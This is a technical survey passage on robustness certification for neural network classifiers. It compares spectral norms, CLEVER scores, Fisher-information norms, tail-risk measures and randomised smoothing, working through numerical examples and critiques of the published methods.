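The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. Let N be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 0). Applying N twice always gives zero, so its only eigenvalue is 0, and so is its spectral radius. But N sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), which has the same length, so its spectral norm is 1. Replacing the entry 1 with 1,000 raises the spectral norm to 1,000 but leaves the spectral radius at 0.

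A certifier that used the spectral radius to measure sensitivity would be unsound. Suppose a linear network applies the matrix N = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], so that its first output is x₂, and suppose its margin is 1 − x₂. The exact ℓ2 radius at (0, 0) is 1, but the spectral radius of N is 0, so the certifier would return an infinite radius.

The spectral radius scales correctly, since multiplying A by t multiplies its spectral radius by |t|, but it is neither subadditive nor submultiplicative. N and Nᵀ both have spectral radius 0, but their sum N + Nᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), has spectral radius 1. Their product NNᵀ, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), also has spectral radius 1.

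The spectral radius governs long-run growth when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. For every matrix norm, ‖Aᵏ‖^(1/k) approaches the spectral radius of A as k grows. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5. The top-right entry of its k-th power is 20k × 0.5ᵏ, which is 10 after one step, 10 after two and about 0.2 after ten. In a recurrent network that applied this matrix at every step, a small change would eventually die out, but a certificate for the output after one step would still have to allow for a tenfold increase.

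For a symmetric matrix, the spectral radius equals the spectral norm, so the largest absolute eigenvalue is a safe measure there.

### Removing a weight can raise the spectral norm

The spectral norm satisfies the norm axioms and is submultiplicative, but deleting a weight can increase it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm √2, about 1.414. Replacing the −1 with 0 raises the norm to about 1.618, so a certificate that divides a margin by this norm gives a radius about 13% smaller for the same margin.

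The deleted weight was cancelling part of the input. For an input in the direction (1, 1), the second row computes 1 − 1 = 0. Without the −1 it computes 1, so the output is longer. The spectral norm is the exact ℓ2 sensitivity of a linear layer, so the layer has become more sensitive. Anyone who prunes a network therefore has to recompute its certificates.

A weaker kind of monotonicity does hold, in that ‖A‖ ≤ ‖B‖ if every entry of A has an absolute value no larger than the matching entry of B. In *Orthant-Monotonic Norms and Additive D-Stability*, Ofir and Margaliot (2026) give a short argument for every norm that depends only on the absolute values of a vector's entries, which includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each entry of Ax is at most the matching entry of B|x| in absolute value, where |x| is x without its signs, and x and |x| have the same norm. In the example, B is the matrix of four ones,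 and its norm of 2 bounds both 1.414 and 1.618. When someone knows the weights only to within a range, the norm of the matrix of largest possible absolute values bounds the norm of every possible weight matrix.

The ℓ∞-induced norm, the largest sum of absolute values along a row, also has the stronger property, because setting an entry to zero can only lower a row's sum or leave it unchanged. In the example, the first row gives a norm of 2 both before and after the deletion. The ℓ1-induced norm, the largest sum of absolute values along a column, has the property for the same reason.

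### Norms in which ReLU amplifies

Norms that depend only on the absolute values of the coordinates are called monotonic, because reducing the absolute value of a coordinate never increases them. Ofir and Margaliot study a larger family, the orthant-monotonic norms. A norm belongs to this family if setting a coordinate to zero never increases it. Their example on the plane is the ℓ∞ norm when both coordinates have the same sign and the ℓ1 norm when the signs differ. The norm of (1, 1) is 1 and the norm of (1, −1) is 2, so it depends on the signs, but setting one coordinate of either vector to zero leaves a norm of 1.

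The distinction matters because ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero. Between any two inputs, ReLU multiplies the change in each coordinate by a number from 0 to 1, so it acts on the difference as a diagonal matrix with those entries. A norm is orthant-monotonic exactly when every diagonal matrix with non-negative entries has an induced norm equal to its largest entry. In such a norm, ReLU never increases distances, so the layer-product bound can count it as a factor of 1.

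In other norms this factor can be wrong. Ofir and Margaliot discuss a norm equal to the larger of |x₁ + 2x₂| and |x₁ + 3x₂|. The vector (2, −1) has size 1 in this norm, but ReLU turns it into (2, 0), which has size 2. Since ReLU maps (0, 0) to itself, it doubles the distance between these two points, and a layer product that assigns ReLU a factor of 1 could certify too large a radius. The perturbation set is also odd, because an adversary with a budget of 1 may change the inputs by (2, −1) but not by (2, 0), which leaves the second input unchanged.

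Orthant-monotonic norms do not always satisfy the rule about absolute values. In the mixed ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norm, the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1 and −1 sends (1, 1) to (1, −1), which doubles its norm. Taking the absolute value of each entry gives the identity matrix, whose norm is 1.

### The norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A common shortcut is to rearrange the kernel into a matrix with one row for each output channel and take that matrix's spectral norm. The result is not the layer's own spectral norm, because each input value contributes to the output at several positions.

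Suppose a layer acts on four numbers arranged in a circle and adds each number to its neighbour. Its kernel, (1, 1), has norm √2 when treated as a one-row matrix. But the layer sends (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2, 2), so the layer's norm is at least 2. A certificate based on √2 would give a radius about 41% too large.

The exact norm comes from the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) uses the fact that a circular convolution multiplies each wave by its own factor. The layer's norm is the largest absolute value of these factors. For the kernel (1, 1) and an input of four numbers, the absolute values are 2, √2, 0 and √2, so the norm is 2. The norm of the rearranged kernel is the root mean square of these values, but a certificate needs their maximum. With several channels, each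 frequency has a matrix instead of a single factor, and the layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among those matrices.

The error can be large. A 3 × 3 kernel of ones has norm 3 as a rearranged matrix, but the layer multiplies a constant image by 9. In a stack of ten such layers, using the matrix norm would understate the product of the layer norms by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Margaryan and Hamelryck store a layer's Fourier factors as its weights, so computing the exact norm takes almost no extra computation. They placed such layers on top of a fixed network that turns CIFAR-10 images into features. These layers had about a third of the parameters of ordinary dense layers, with similar accuracy and larger certified radii. The radii are distances between features, so a guarantee about pixel changes would also require a bound on how much the fixed network amplifies them.

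### The slope at one input

For a nonlinear network, the closest counterpart of a weight matrix is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its spectral norm at x is the exact ℓ2 sensitivity to infinitely small changes at x, but it does not necessarily bound the effect of larger changes. For example, the function 100 · ReLU(x − 0.1) has slope 0 at x = 0 but rises by 10 when x moves from 0 to 0.2.

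The Jacobian norm at a fixed input is nevertheless a seminorm on differentiable functions. By the chain rule, it is also submultiplicative if we evaluate the outer function's Jacobian at the inner function's output. A measure can therefore satisfy these axioms and still be useless as a certificate.

Taking the largest Jacobian norm over a ball of radius R restores soundness. If the margin changes at a rate of at most L inside that ball, then every input change smaller than both margin/L and R is safe. For example, the margin 5 − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.1) has an exact radius of 0.15 at x = 0. With R = 0.1, the margin is constant in the ball, so L = 0 and the certified radius is 0.1. With R = 0.2, L is 100 and the certified radius drops to 0.05. Both results are sound, so a certifier can try several values of R and keep the largest certified radius.

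### CLEVER

The largest slope in a ball is hard to find in high dimensions, so Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling to compute the CLEVER score. Their program draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around the input and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, a choice based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in random samples. This distribution has a finite upper end, which the program uses as L, its estimate of the largest slope. The score is the smaller of margin/L and R.

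For nearly all images, a statistical test found no conflict between the recorded maxima and the fitted distribution. But the distribution is fitted only to sampled slopes, so a good fit cannot rule out a steep region that no sample reached. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so 99% of points drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR-10 image are at least 4.99 from that image. Weng and colleagues used this radius, while the average ℓ2 score of their CIFAR-10 convolutional network was 0.072. Almost all the samples were therefore much farther from the image than the changes the score is supposed to cover.

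Attacks can test a score directly. The score fails if it exceeds the distance to an adversarial example that an attack has found. On two of three ImageNet networks, at most 4% of the scores failed. On the third, Inception-v3, up to 25% of the ℓ2 scores failed, though by fairly small amounts. None of the ℓ∞ scores failed.

A defence that caps the output of each ReLU in a digit classifier raised the average ℓ2 score from 1.26 to 3.31 when the target was the class the network considered least likely. The network became no harder to attack, since Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 2.38 before the defence and 2.35 after it. The defended network's average score therefore exceeded the average size of successful attacks. A capped neuron has slope zero above its cap, which may be why the sampled slopes fell.

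### The gradient-masking objection

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as the phenomenon in which a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. Goodfellow used a staircase function whose sampled slopes are all zero to argue that masking makes CLEVER fail just as it makes attacks fail. He added that a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the slopes are uninformative.

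Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the CLEVER score is meant for developers who can see the whole network. A developer who knows that the network rounds its inputs can round each sampled point but calculate the gradient as though it had not been rounded. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, where the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without any transformation, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so gradient masking no longer inflated the score.

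The reply covers only masking that the developer knows about and can separate from the rest of the network, and Goodfellow had already accepted that estimates might be reasonable in that case. It does not address steep ramps that training has produced inside the network and nobody has identified. The estimate is also still not a bound. In the one-input network with margin 1 − |x| and inputs rounded up to multiples of 1/255, the method would find a slope of 1 and report a radius of 1 at x = 0, which is larger than the exact radius of 254/255.

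The same paper defines a second version of the score that uses curvature. Let γ be the margin at the input, b the length of its gradient there, and a the largest spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives within the ball. A change of length r leaves the margin at least γ − br − ar²/2. Setting this bound to zero gives the exact radius, √2, for the margin 1 − x²/2 at x = 0, while dividing the margin by the largest slope in a ball gives at most 1. The formula is a theorem for smooth networks, but the program again estimates a from samples. The formula also doesn't suit ReLU networks, whose curvature is zero wherever it exists. On a smooth CIFAR-10 network, the curvature version gave the higher score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for 24% when the target was random.

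### The Fisher-information norm

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose to measure how sensitive these probabilities are. If pₖ is the probability of class k and gₖ is the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input, the Fisher information matrix is

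F(x) = Σ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ.

For a small change δ, the relative entropy between the old and new probabilities is about ½ δᵀF(x)δ. F is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is its spectral norm, and the matching eigenvector is the direction in which a small change alters the probabilities most.

Zhang and colleagues average this norm, or its reciprocal, over a dataset. They present the result as an attack-independent measure of worst-case sensitivity and a diagnostic to use alongside attacks. In one experiment, training a network against Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) lowered the average norm by 66% and the attack's success rate from 94% to 30%. They also compared four networks on CIFAR-10, using CW and another standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

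| Network | Average Fisher norm | Average reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The networks with the highest and lowest norms are also the most and least vulnerable to CW. Of the other two, ViT-B-16 has the lower norm, but both attacks succeeded against it more often than against ResNet18. Averaging reciprocals reverses the order of these two norms, so the ranking depends on how one averages. Norms and vulnerability agree even less across datasets. ResNet18 had a norm of 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on medical images, yet CW succeeded on 95% of the ImageNet images and 37% of the medical images.

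The paper also ranks designs by upper bounds and predicts that VGG16 is less robust than ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, but VGG16 is the most robust of the four in the table. Comparing upper bounds cannot establish the order of the true values, and these bounds also approximate a convolutional layer's norm by the norm of its kernel. The bound on F in the main text lacks a factor of 2 that the appendix includes. With two classes and scores x and −x, the Fisher norm at x = 0 is 1, but the bound without the factor is 0.5.

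A more basic problem is that the Fisher norm changes when the scores are rescaled, even though the decisions stay the same. Let a network with one input x have class scores αx and 0, with α > 0. The first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−αx)), and the Fisher norm is α²p(1 − p). At x = 1 the decision changes when the input reaches 0, so the exact radius is 1 for every α. The Fisher norm is 0.197 for α = 1, 0.420 for α = 2 and 0.005 for α = 10. Doubling the scores therefore makes the network look about twice as sensitive, while multiplying them by ten makes it look about 43 times less sensitive. The norm is not homogeneous of any degree in α, so dividing it by a power of the margin cannot remove the dependence on α.

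The cause is the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the network is confident. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage because they take confidence as a sign of a stable region. They also note that very confident outputs made the norm extremely small on handwritten digits. In the table, the average reciprocal for VGG16 is 97,686, but the reciprocal of its average norm is about 11. A few very confident predictions could produce this gap.

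The Fisher norm describes only small changes. With α = 10, moving from x = 1 to x = −1 reverses the probabilities, and the relative entropy is about 10, but the formula ½ δᵀF(x)δ gives 0.009. Zhang and colleagues found the approximation accurate in tests with image changes of up to 8/255, but those tests do not establish a bound. The norm is better suited to questions about the probabilities themselves, such as whether slight noise will alter a reported risk of disease.

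### Condition number and spectral entropy

Some spectral quantities describe only how a matrix's singular values compare with one another. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) uses two of them to study attributions, which explain how much each input contributed to a network's output. The attribution condition number is the Jacobian's largest singular value divided by the median one. The spectral entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the kth singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is low when one singular value dominates.

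Both quantities have degree 0, so multiplying a matrix by a positive constant doesn't change them. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1) and (1000, 1000) both have condition number 1 and entropy log 2, although the second amplifies every change a thousand times as much. The diagonal matrix with entries (1, 0.1) has a worse condition number, about 1.8, but never lengthens a vector.

One of Katende's theorems has this problem. It states that the average squared change in the output, for random perturbations of average squared length ε², is at most Kε² times the exponential of the entropy, where K depends only on the number of outputs. For the function tx, the entropy is 0, so the bound is Kε². The average squared change is t²ε², which exceeds the bound whenever t² > K. For a linear map, multiplying the bound by the square of the largest singular value would fix the inequality.

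The paper also defines an overall stability index, which is the largest of several quantities, including the Jacobian norm and some measures of sensitivity to the weights. If a hidden unit's input weight changes from 1 to 10 and its output weight from 1 to 0.1, the function stays the same, but the slope with respect to the weights at x = 1 rises from 1.4 to 10. The index can therefore change even when the sensitivity to inputs does not.

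Scale-free quantities can still be informative about attributions, since an explanation may depend more on a gradient's direction than on its length. But in Katende's image experiments, entropy and condition number correlated only weakly with the instability of attributions for individual inputs.

### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, a standard tool in control theory, violates subadditivity but is safe in a certificate. The violation alone therefore does not explain why the spectral radius, which also violates subadditivity, is unsafe.

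Control engineers use the structured singular value to analyse feedback systems in which some components have uncertain behaviour. A matrix M describes the known part of the system, and a matrix Δ describes the uncertain part. A signal v that goes once round the loop returns as MΔv. The system fails if some non-zero signal can sustain itself, so that v = MΔv. The system's exact robust radius is the smallest spectral norm of any Δ with a given structure that causes failure. The structured singular value is the reciprocal of this radius, or 0 if no Δ with that structure causes failure.

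Suppose Δ must be diagonal, with entries δ₁ and δ₂ for two separate uncertain components. With M = N, signals can pass from the second component to the first but not back, so no uncertainty, however large, can close the loop, and the structured singular value is 0. It is also 0 for Nᵀ, where signals pass only from the first component to the second. With M = N + Nᵀ, a signal can travel around the loop, and each trip multiplies it by δ₁δ₂. The signal sustains itself when δ₁ = δ₂ = 1, so the structured singular value is 1, which is greater than the sum of the values for N and Nᵀ.

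Subadditivity fails here because two systems that are safe by themselves can form a dangerous loop when joined. If a subadditive measure were 0 for both parts, it would also have to be 0 for the combination, even though the combination is dangerous. Without subadditivity, an engineer cannot certify a combined system by adding bounds for its parts.

The structured singular value is also homogeneous, and allowing more kinds of Δ never lowers it. It equals the spectral norm if Δ may be any complex matrix, and the spectral radius if Δ must be a complex multiple of the identity. The spectral radius is thus an exact worst-case measure for a very restricted set of perturbations, but it is unsafe for neural networks, whose perturbations are not of that kind.

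Computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, so engineers usually bound it from above by the smallest spectral norm of DMD⁻¹ over diagonal matrices D with positive diagonal entries. Finding this bound resembles finding the best rescaling of a ReLU network's hidden units. For M = N and D with diagonal entries 1 and λ, the norm is 1/λ, which approaches the exact value of 0 as λ grows.

### The logarithmic norm

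A norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a system that shrinks differences from one that enlarges them at the same rate. The logarithmic norm can. For a square matrix A, it is the limit of

(‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h

as h > 0 shrinks to zero, where I is the identity matrix. For ℓ2 it equals the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. The matrices I and −I both have norm 1, but their logarithmic norms are 1 and −1.

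The logarithmic norm suits systems that change continuously according to x′ = Ax. If A has logarithmic norm c, the distance between two solutions after time t is at most e^(ct) times the initial distance. It also suits residual networks whose blocks make small changes. With h = 0.1, ten blocks of the form x − hx multiply every distance by 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. Bounding each block by 1 + h‖−I‖ gives 1.1¹⁰, about 2.6, because −I and I have the same norm.

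A certificate for such a network cannot use 1 + hc for each block, because the limit discards small terms that can accumulate. For example, the matrix A with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) has logarithmic norm 0, so 1 + hc is 1. But when h = 0.1, each block multiplies lengths by √1.01, and 1,000 blocks multiply them by about 145. Calculating ‖I + hA‖ directly avoids this error.

Ofir and Margaliot list properties of the logarithmic norm that closely match those of a coherent risk measure. The logarithmic norm is subadditive and positively homogeneous, and adding cI to a matrix A adds c to A's logarithmic norm. If the underlying norm is monotonic, the logarithmic norm is also monotone for matrices whose off-diagonal entries are non-negative. It is not a seminorm, because it can be negative. It is also not submultiplicative, because N and Nᵀ each have the value 0.5 and their product has the value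 1.

Ofir and Margaliot's main result concerns damping, which subtracts a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries from A. Damping can make a stable system unstable. For the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (1, −2), both eigenvalues have real part −0.5, so disturbances in x′ = Ax die out. Damping of 2 on the second variable alone raises the largest real part of the eigenvalues to 0.30, and disturbances then grow. The ℓ2 logarithmic norm falls from 1.30 to 1.19, but it was positive even before damping, so it never guaranteed that disturbances would die out. Ofir and Margaliot prove that orthant-monotonic norms are exactly the norms for which damping never raises the logarithmic norm of any matrix. A system whose logarithmic norm is negative in such a norm therefore stays stable under any amount of damping on any of its variables.

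## Quantiles, random noise and ensembles in place of a single worst case

A single bad perturbation determines the exact worst-case loss, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. Researchers have tried to reduce its influence by averaging over perturbations, noisy copies of an input, or several networks. Some of these averages lose properties of the worst case, and only some still guarantee anything against an attacker.

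### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) replace the largest loss with a quantile. They choose a distribution over the perturbation set, such as the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. The measure is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an input counts as robust when a random perturbation causes an error with probability at most ρ.

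A quantile has three of the four properties of a coherent risk measure but lacks the fourth, subadditivity. Suppose there are 100 equally likely perturbations and two losses, which equal 1 on disjoint sets of 4 perturbations each and 0 elsewhere. With ρ = 5%, each loss has a quantile of 0, because it exceeds 0 on only 4% of the perturbations. Their sum exceeds 0 on 8%, so its quantile is 1, which is greater than the sum of the two quantiles.

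This matters for classifiers with several classes. A worst-case verifier can check the nine margins of a ten-class network separately, but if each margin fails on a different 4% of perturbations, the decision fails on 36%. To guarantee at most 5% in total, someone checking the margins separately would have to limit each margin's failures to 5/9 of a percent.

Enlarging the perturbation set can also make a network look more robust. Suppose a one-input network errs only for x between 0.9 and 1, and the original input is 0. Uniform perturbations of up to 1 in either direction cause errors 5% of the time, while perturbations of up to 2 cause them 2.5% of the time. If the test tolerates an error rate of 3%, the network fails at radius 1 and passes at radius 2.

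Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply a similar tolerance to the Lipschitz condition. They require that, for a random pair of inputs at most δ apart, the output change is at most k times the input change with probability at least 1 − ε. Under this condition, multiplying the constants of two functions does not always give a valid constant for their composition. Let inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, f(x) = x/100 and g(y) = min(100y, 1). The function g is constant above 0.01, so for small δ it satisfies the condition with k = 0 on about 99% of close pairs, and f satisfies it with k = 0.01 on all of them. The product of the constants is 0, but g(f(x)) = x, so the output changes as much as the input. This happens because f sends every input into the small region where g is steep.

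### How much a small tolerance gives away

For images, tolerating errors on 1% of random perturbations removes most of the adversary's power. Consider a margin that is linear with a gradient of length 1, and perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε. Most random perturbations are nearly at right angles to the gradient, so only 1% of them lower the margin by more than about 0.042ε. A 1% tolerance is therefore like limiting the adversary to a radius of about 0.042ε. With a tolerance of one in a million, that radius is still only about 0.086ε.

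Robey and colleagues regard this as an advantage. For two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions, they compare the error of the best probabilistically robust linear classifier with the lowest error possible on unperturbed inputs. For any fixed ρ between 0 and ½, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but at ρ = 0 it does not vanish. They argue that worst-case training gives up a lot of accuracy to protect against rare events. That is a good argument for random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but a weaker one for attackers, who look for the rare events on purpose.

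In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained with their method had 93.8% accuracy on clean images and classified 88.6% of images correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. But its accuracy fell to 0.7% under attack by projected gradient descent (PGD). A network trained against that attack had 84.4% accuracy on clean images and 47.1% under attack.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found a flaw in the quantile loss. Suppose x = 0 belongs to class A, but the network assigns inputs between −0.01 and 0.01 to class B. Uniform perturbations of up to 0.5 in either direction cause an error 2% of the time, so with a tolerance of 5% the loss is zero, even though the network misclassifies the original input. They fixed this by counting an input as a failure if the network misclassifies it or if more than a share ρ of its perturbations cause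 errors.

### Averaging the worst perturbations

One can average the loss over the worst 5% of perturbations instead of discarding them. In finance, this tail mean is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example with 100 perturbations, each loss equals 1 on four of its worst five perturbations and 0 on the fifth, so its tail mean is 0.8. The sum of the losses equals 1 on all of its worst five, so its tail mean is 1, less than 0.8 + 0.8. The tail mean is a coherent risk measure, so it is subadditive for all losses. It equals the largest expected loss an adversary can achieve by choosing a distribution that gives no perturbation more than 20 times its nominal probability.

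The tail mean is never below the quantile, and Robey and colleagues cite a proof that it is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. So if the loss is the negative of the margin and its tail mean is below zero, the decision holds on at least 95% of perturbations. A bound on the tail mean can therefore support the same claim as a quantile, and adding the bounds for the parts of a sum gives a bound for the whole sum.

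There is also a convenient formula, which Li and colleagues use to estimate losses on the worst subpopulation. For a tail of size α and any threshold η,

tail mean ≤ η + (average amount by which the loss exceeds η, counting 0 when it does not) / α,

with equality for the best η. In the example, η = 0 gives 0 + 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, which is exact, and η = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.02/0.05 = 0.9. A poor threshold therefore loosens the bound without making it false, provided the average is exact. Robey and colleagues train networks by adjusting η and the weights together, estimating the average from random perturbations.

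For losses of 0 and 1, the tail mean is the error share t divided by ρ, up to a maximum of 1. Bungert and colleagues identify min(t/ρ, 1) as the smallest concave function that is never below the hard threshold at ρ. Concavity allows them to prove that a best classifier exists. For the hard threshold, they could prove this only by allowing classifiers to give fractional answers. For the network that misclassifies inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, the tail mean at x = 0 is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the error now counts, but less than a full mistake.

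The tail mean is still not monotone in the perturbation set. For the network that errs between 0.9 and 1, the mean of the worst 5% falls from 1 to 0.5 when the radius grows from 1 to 2.

### Power means

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use another scale between the mean and the maximum. For a non-negative loss ℓ, their measure is

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q),

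where E is the average over random perturbations. At q = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Losses of 1, 2 and 6 give 3 for q = 1, about 3.70 for q = 2 and about 5.38 for q = 10.

Power means are positively homogeneous and subadditive, but they violate translation equivariance. Adding 1 to each loss gives 2, 3 and 7, whose power mean for q = 2 is about 4.55, not the 4.70 that equivariance requires. Power means also require non-negative losses, so the negative of a margin cannot be used as the loss. With absolute values, raising a loss from −2 to 0 would lower the measure.

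A large q gives weight to rare failures, which makes the measure hard to estimate. If one perturbation in 10,000 has loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, the power mean for q = 10 is about 0.40, but a sample of 100 random perturbations will usually contain no errors and give an estimate of 0. For continuous positive losses, Rice and colleagues therefore sample perturbations with probability proportional to ℓ^t, gradually raising t from 0 to q so that the samples move towards high losses. The geometric mean of the sampled losses converges to the power mean, but it is an estimate and not an upper bound.

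Another candidate, the logarithm of the mean exponential loss, has the opposite defect. For losses of 1, 2 and 6 it is about 4.93, and adding 1 to each loss raises it by exactly 1. But doubling the losses raises it to about 10.90, which is more than twice its original value (9.85), so it is neither homogeneous nor subadditive.

| Measure over a fixed distribution | Monotone in the loss | Translation equivariant | Homogeneous | Subadditive |
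|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 95% quantile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean of the worst 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power mean, 1 < q < ∞ | For non-negative losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log of mean exponential | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Does training against attacks also protect against noise?

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks trained with 13 methods. The table shows four of its networks for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The fourth column gives the share of correctly classified images that keep their class under at least 99% of random perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives these images as a share of all test images.

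| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stable under noise, of correct images | Correct and stable, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| With tail mean | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Against PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

The network trained with random noise is stable under random perturbations on 94.9% of the images it classifies correctly, but AutoAttack makes it misclassify every image. A high score against random perturbations is therefore no evidence of worst-case robustness.

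Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free" and cautiously suggest that separate methods for noise may have little practical use. Their conclusion depends on which images are counted. They leave out misclassified images, arguing that a network that is stably wrong is not robust, and criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including them. But leaving those images out also hides the accuracy lost through adversarial training. When all images are counted, the noise-trained network leads by about seven percentage points. That figure seems more relevant for a camera that faces only mild random noise.

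At larger noise levels, their conclusion holds whether misclassified images are excluded or counted as zero. With changes of up to 0.12, correctly classified images keep their class with an average probability of 94.9% after adversarial training and 70.5% after noise training. If misclassified images count as zero, the averages are about 80% and 66%.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can still lead to a worst-case guarantee, but for a different classifier. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) studies the probability p that a network keeps its class under Gaussian input noise. On its own, p describes average behaviour. In the one-input network with margin 1 − |x|, no change smaller than 1 alters the decision at x = 0, but p is below 1 there for every noise level because Gaussian noise sometimes exceeds 1 in size.

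Randomised smoothing turns p into a certificate. It starts with any base classifier f and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g assigns to x the class that f most often gives to x + σz, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. If that class has probability p > ½, then g keeps its decision for every change of Euclidean length less than

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian number and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

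To prove this, suppose an attacker adds δ, which has length D. The noisy inputs then follow the same Gaussian distribution around a shifted centre. Nothing is known about f except that it gives class A to a set of noisy inputs with probability p, so the proof has to allow for the set that loses the most probability in the shift. Let t be the distance of a noisy input from x in the direction of δ. The density after the shift, divided by the density before it, is

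exp((tD − D²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on t and rises with it. The worst set therefore contains the inputs with the lowest t. If a set left out some of these in favour of inputs with higher t, swapping them at equal original probability would lower its probability after the shift. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

The worst set is thus the half-space t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p), which has probability p before the shift. Afterwards t has mean D, so the half-space has probability

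Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

This exceeds ½ exactly when D < σΦ⁻¹(p), and class A then still wins. The argument also shows that σΦ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Smoothing therefore gives a Lipschitz certificate that needs no bound on the network's weights.

The certificate depends only on the decisions of f, so rescaling the scores or hidden units, or any other rewriting of the network that preserves its decisions, leaves the radius unchanged. This doesn't contradict the argument that a fast sound bound cannot be invariant under every rewriting, because the radius applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to f. Suppose the one-input network also assigned inputs between 0.01 and 0.02 to class B. The exact radius of f at x = 0 would fall from 1 to 0.01, but with σ = 0.25 the smoothed classifier would still have a certified radius of about 0.54.

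### What sampling does to the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the certifier draws noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower confidence bound on p. The survey by Li and colleagues classes such methods as probabilistic verification, which means that the probability of certifying an input that is not robust must be at most α. With α = 0.001, a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates on average. But the method scales well because it only has to run the network many times. The survey lists only smoothing methods as reaching ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

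The number of samples limits the radius. If the classifier assigns class A to all 100,000 noisy copies, the confidence bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. No input can receive a larger radius with that many samples, and using 100 times as many raises the limit only to about 4.8σ.

The table applies this to the one-input network at x = 0, where p = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. The last column assumes that the number of errors in the sample is close to its expected value.

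| σ | p | Radius from exact p | Radius from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

With exact probabilities, the radius here grows as the noise level σ decreases, but with sampling it first rises with σ and then falls. A reported radius of 0.38 may reflect the sampling limit rather than a nearby decision boundary.

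The theorem can also be loose. At σ = 1 the smoothed classifier changes its decision at a distance of about 0.93, almost twice the certified radius of 0.48. The proof allows for a base classifier whose class B inputs all lie on one side. In this network they lie on both sides, so moving towards one group means moving away from the other. Too much noise changes the prediction. At σ = 1.5, more than half of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall in class B, so g predicts B where f predicts A.

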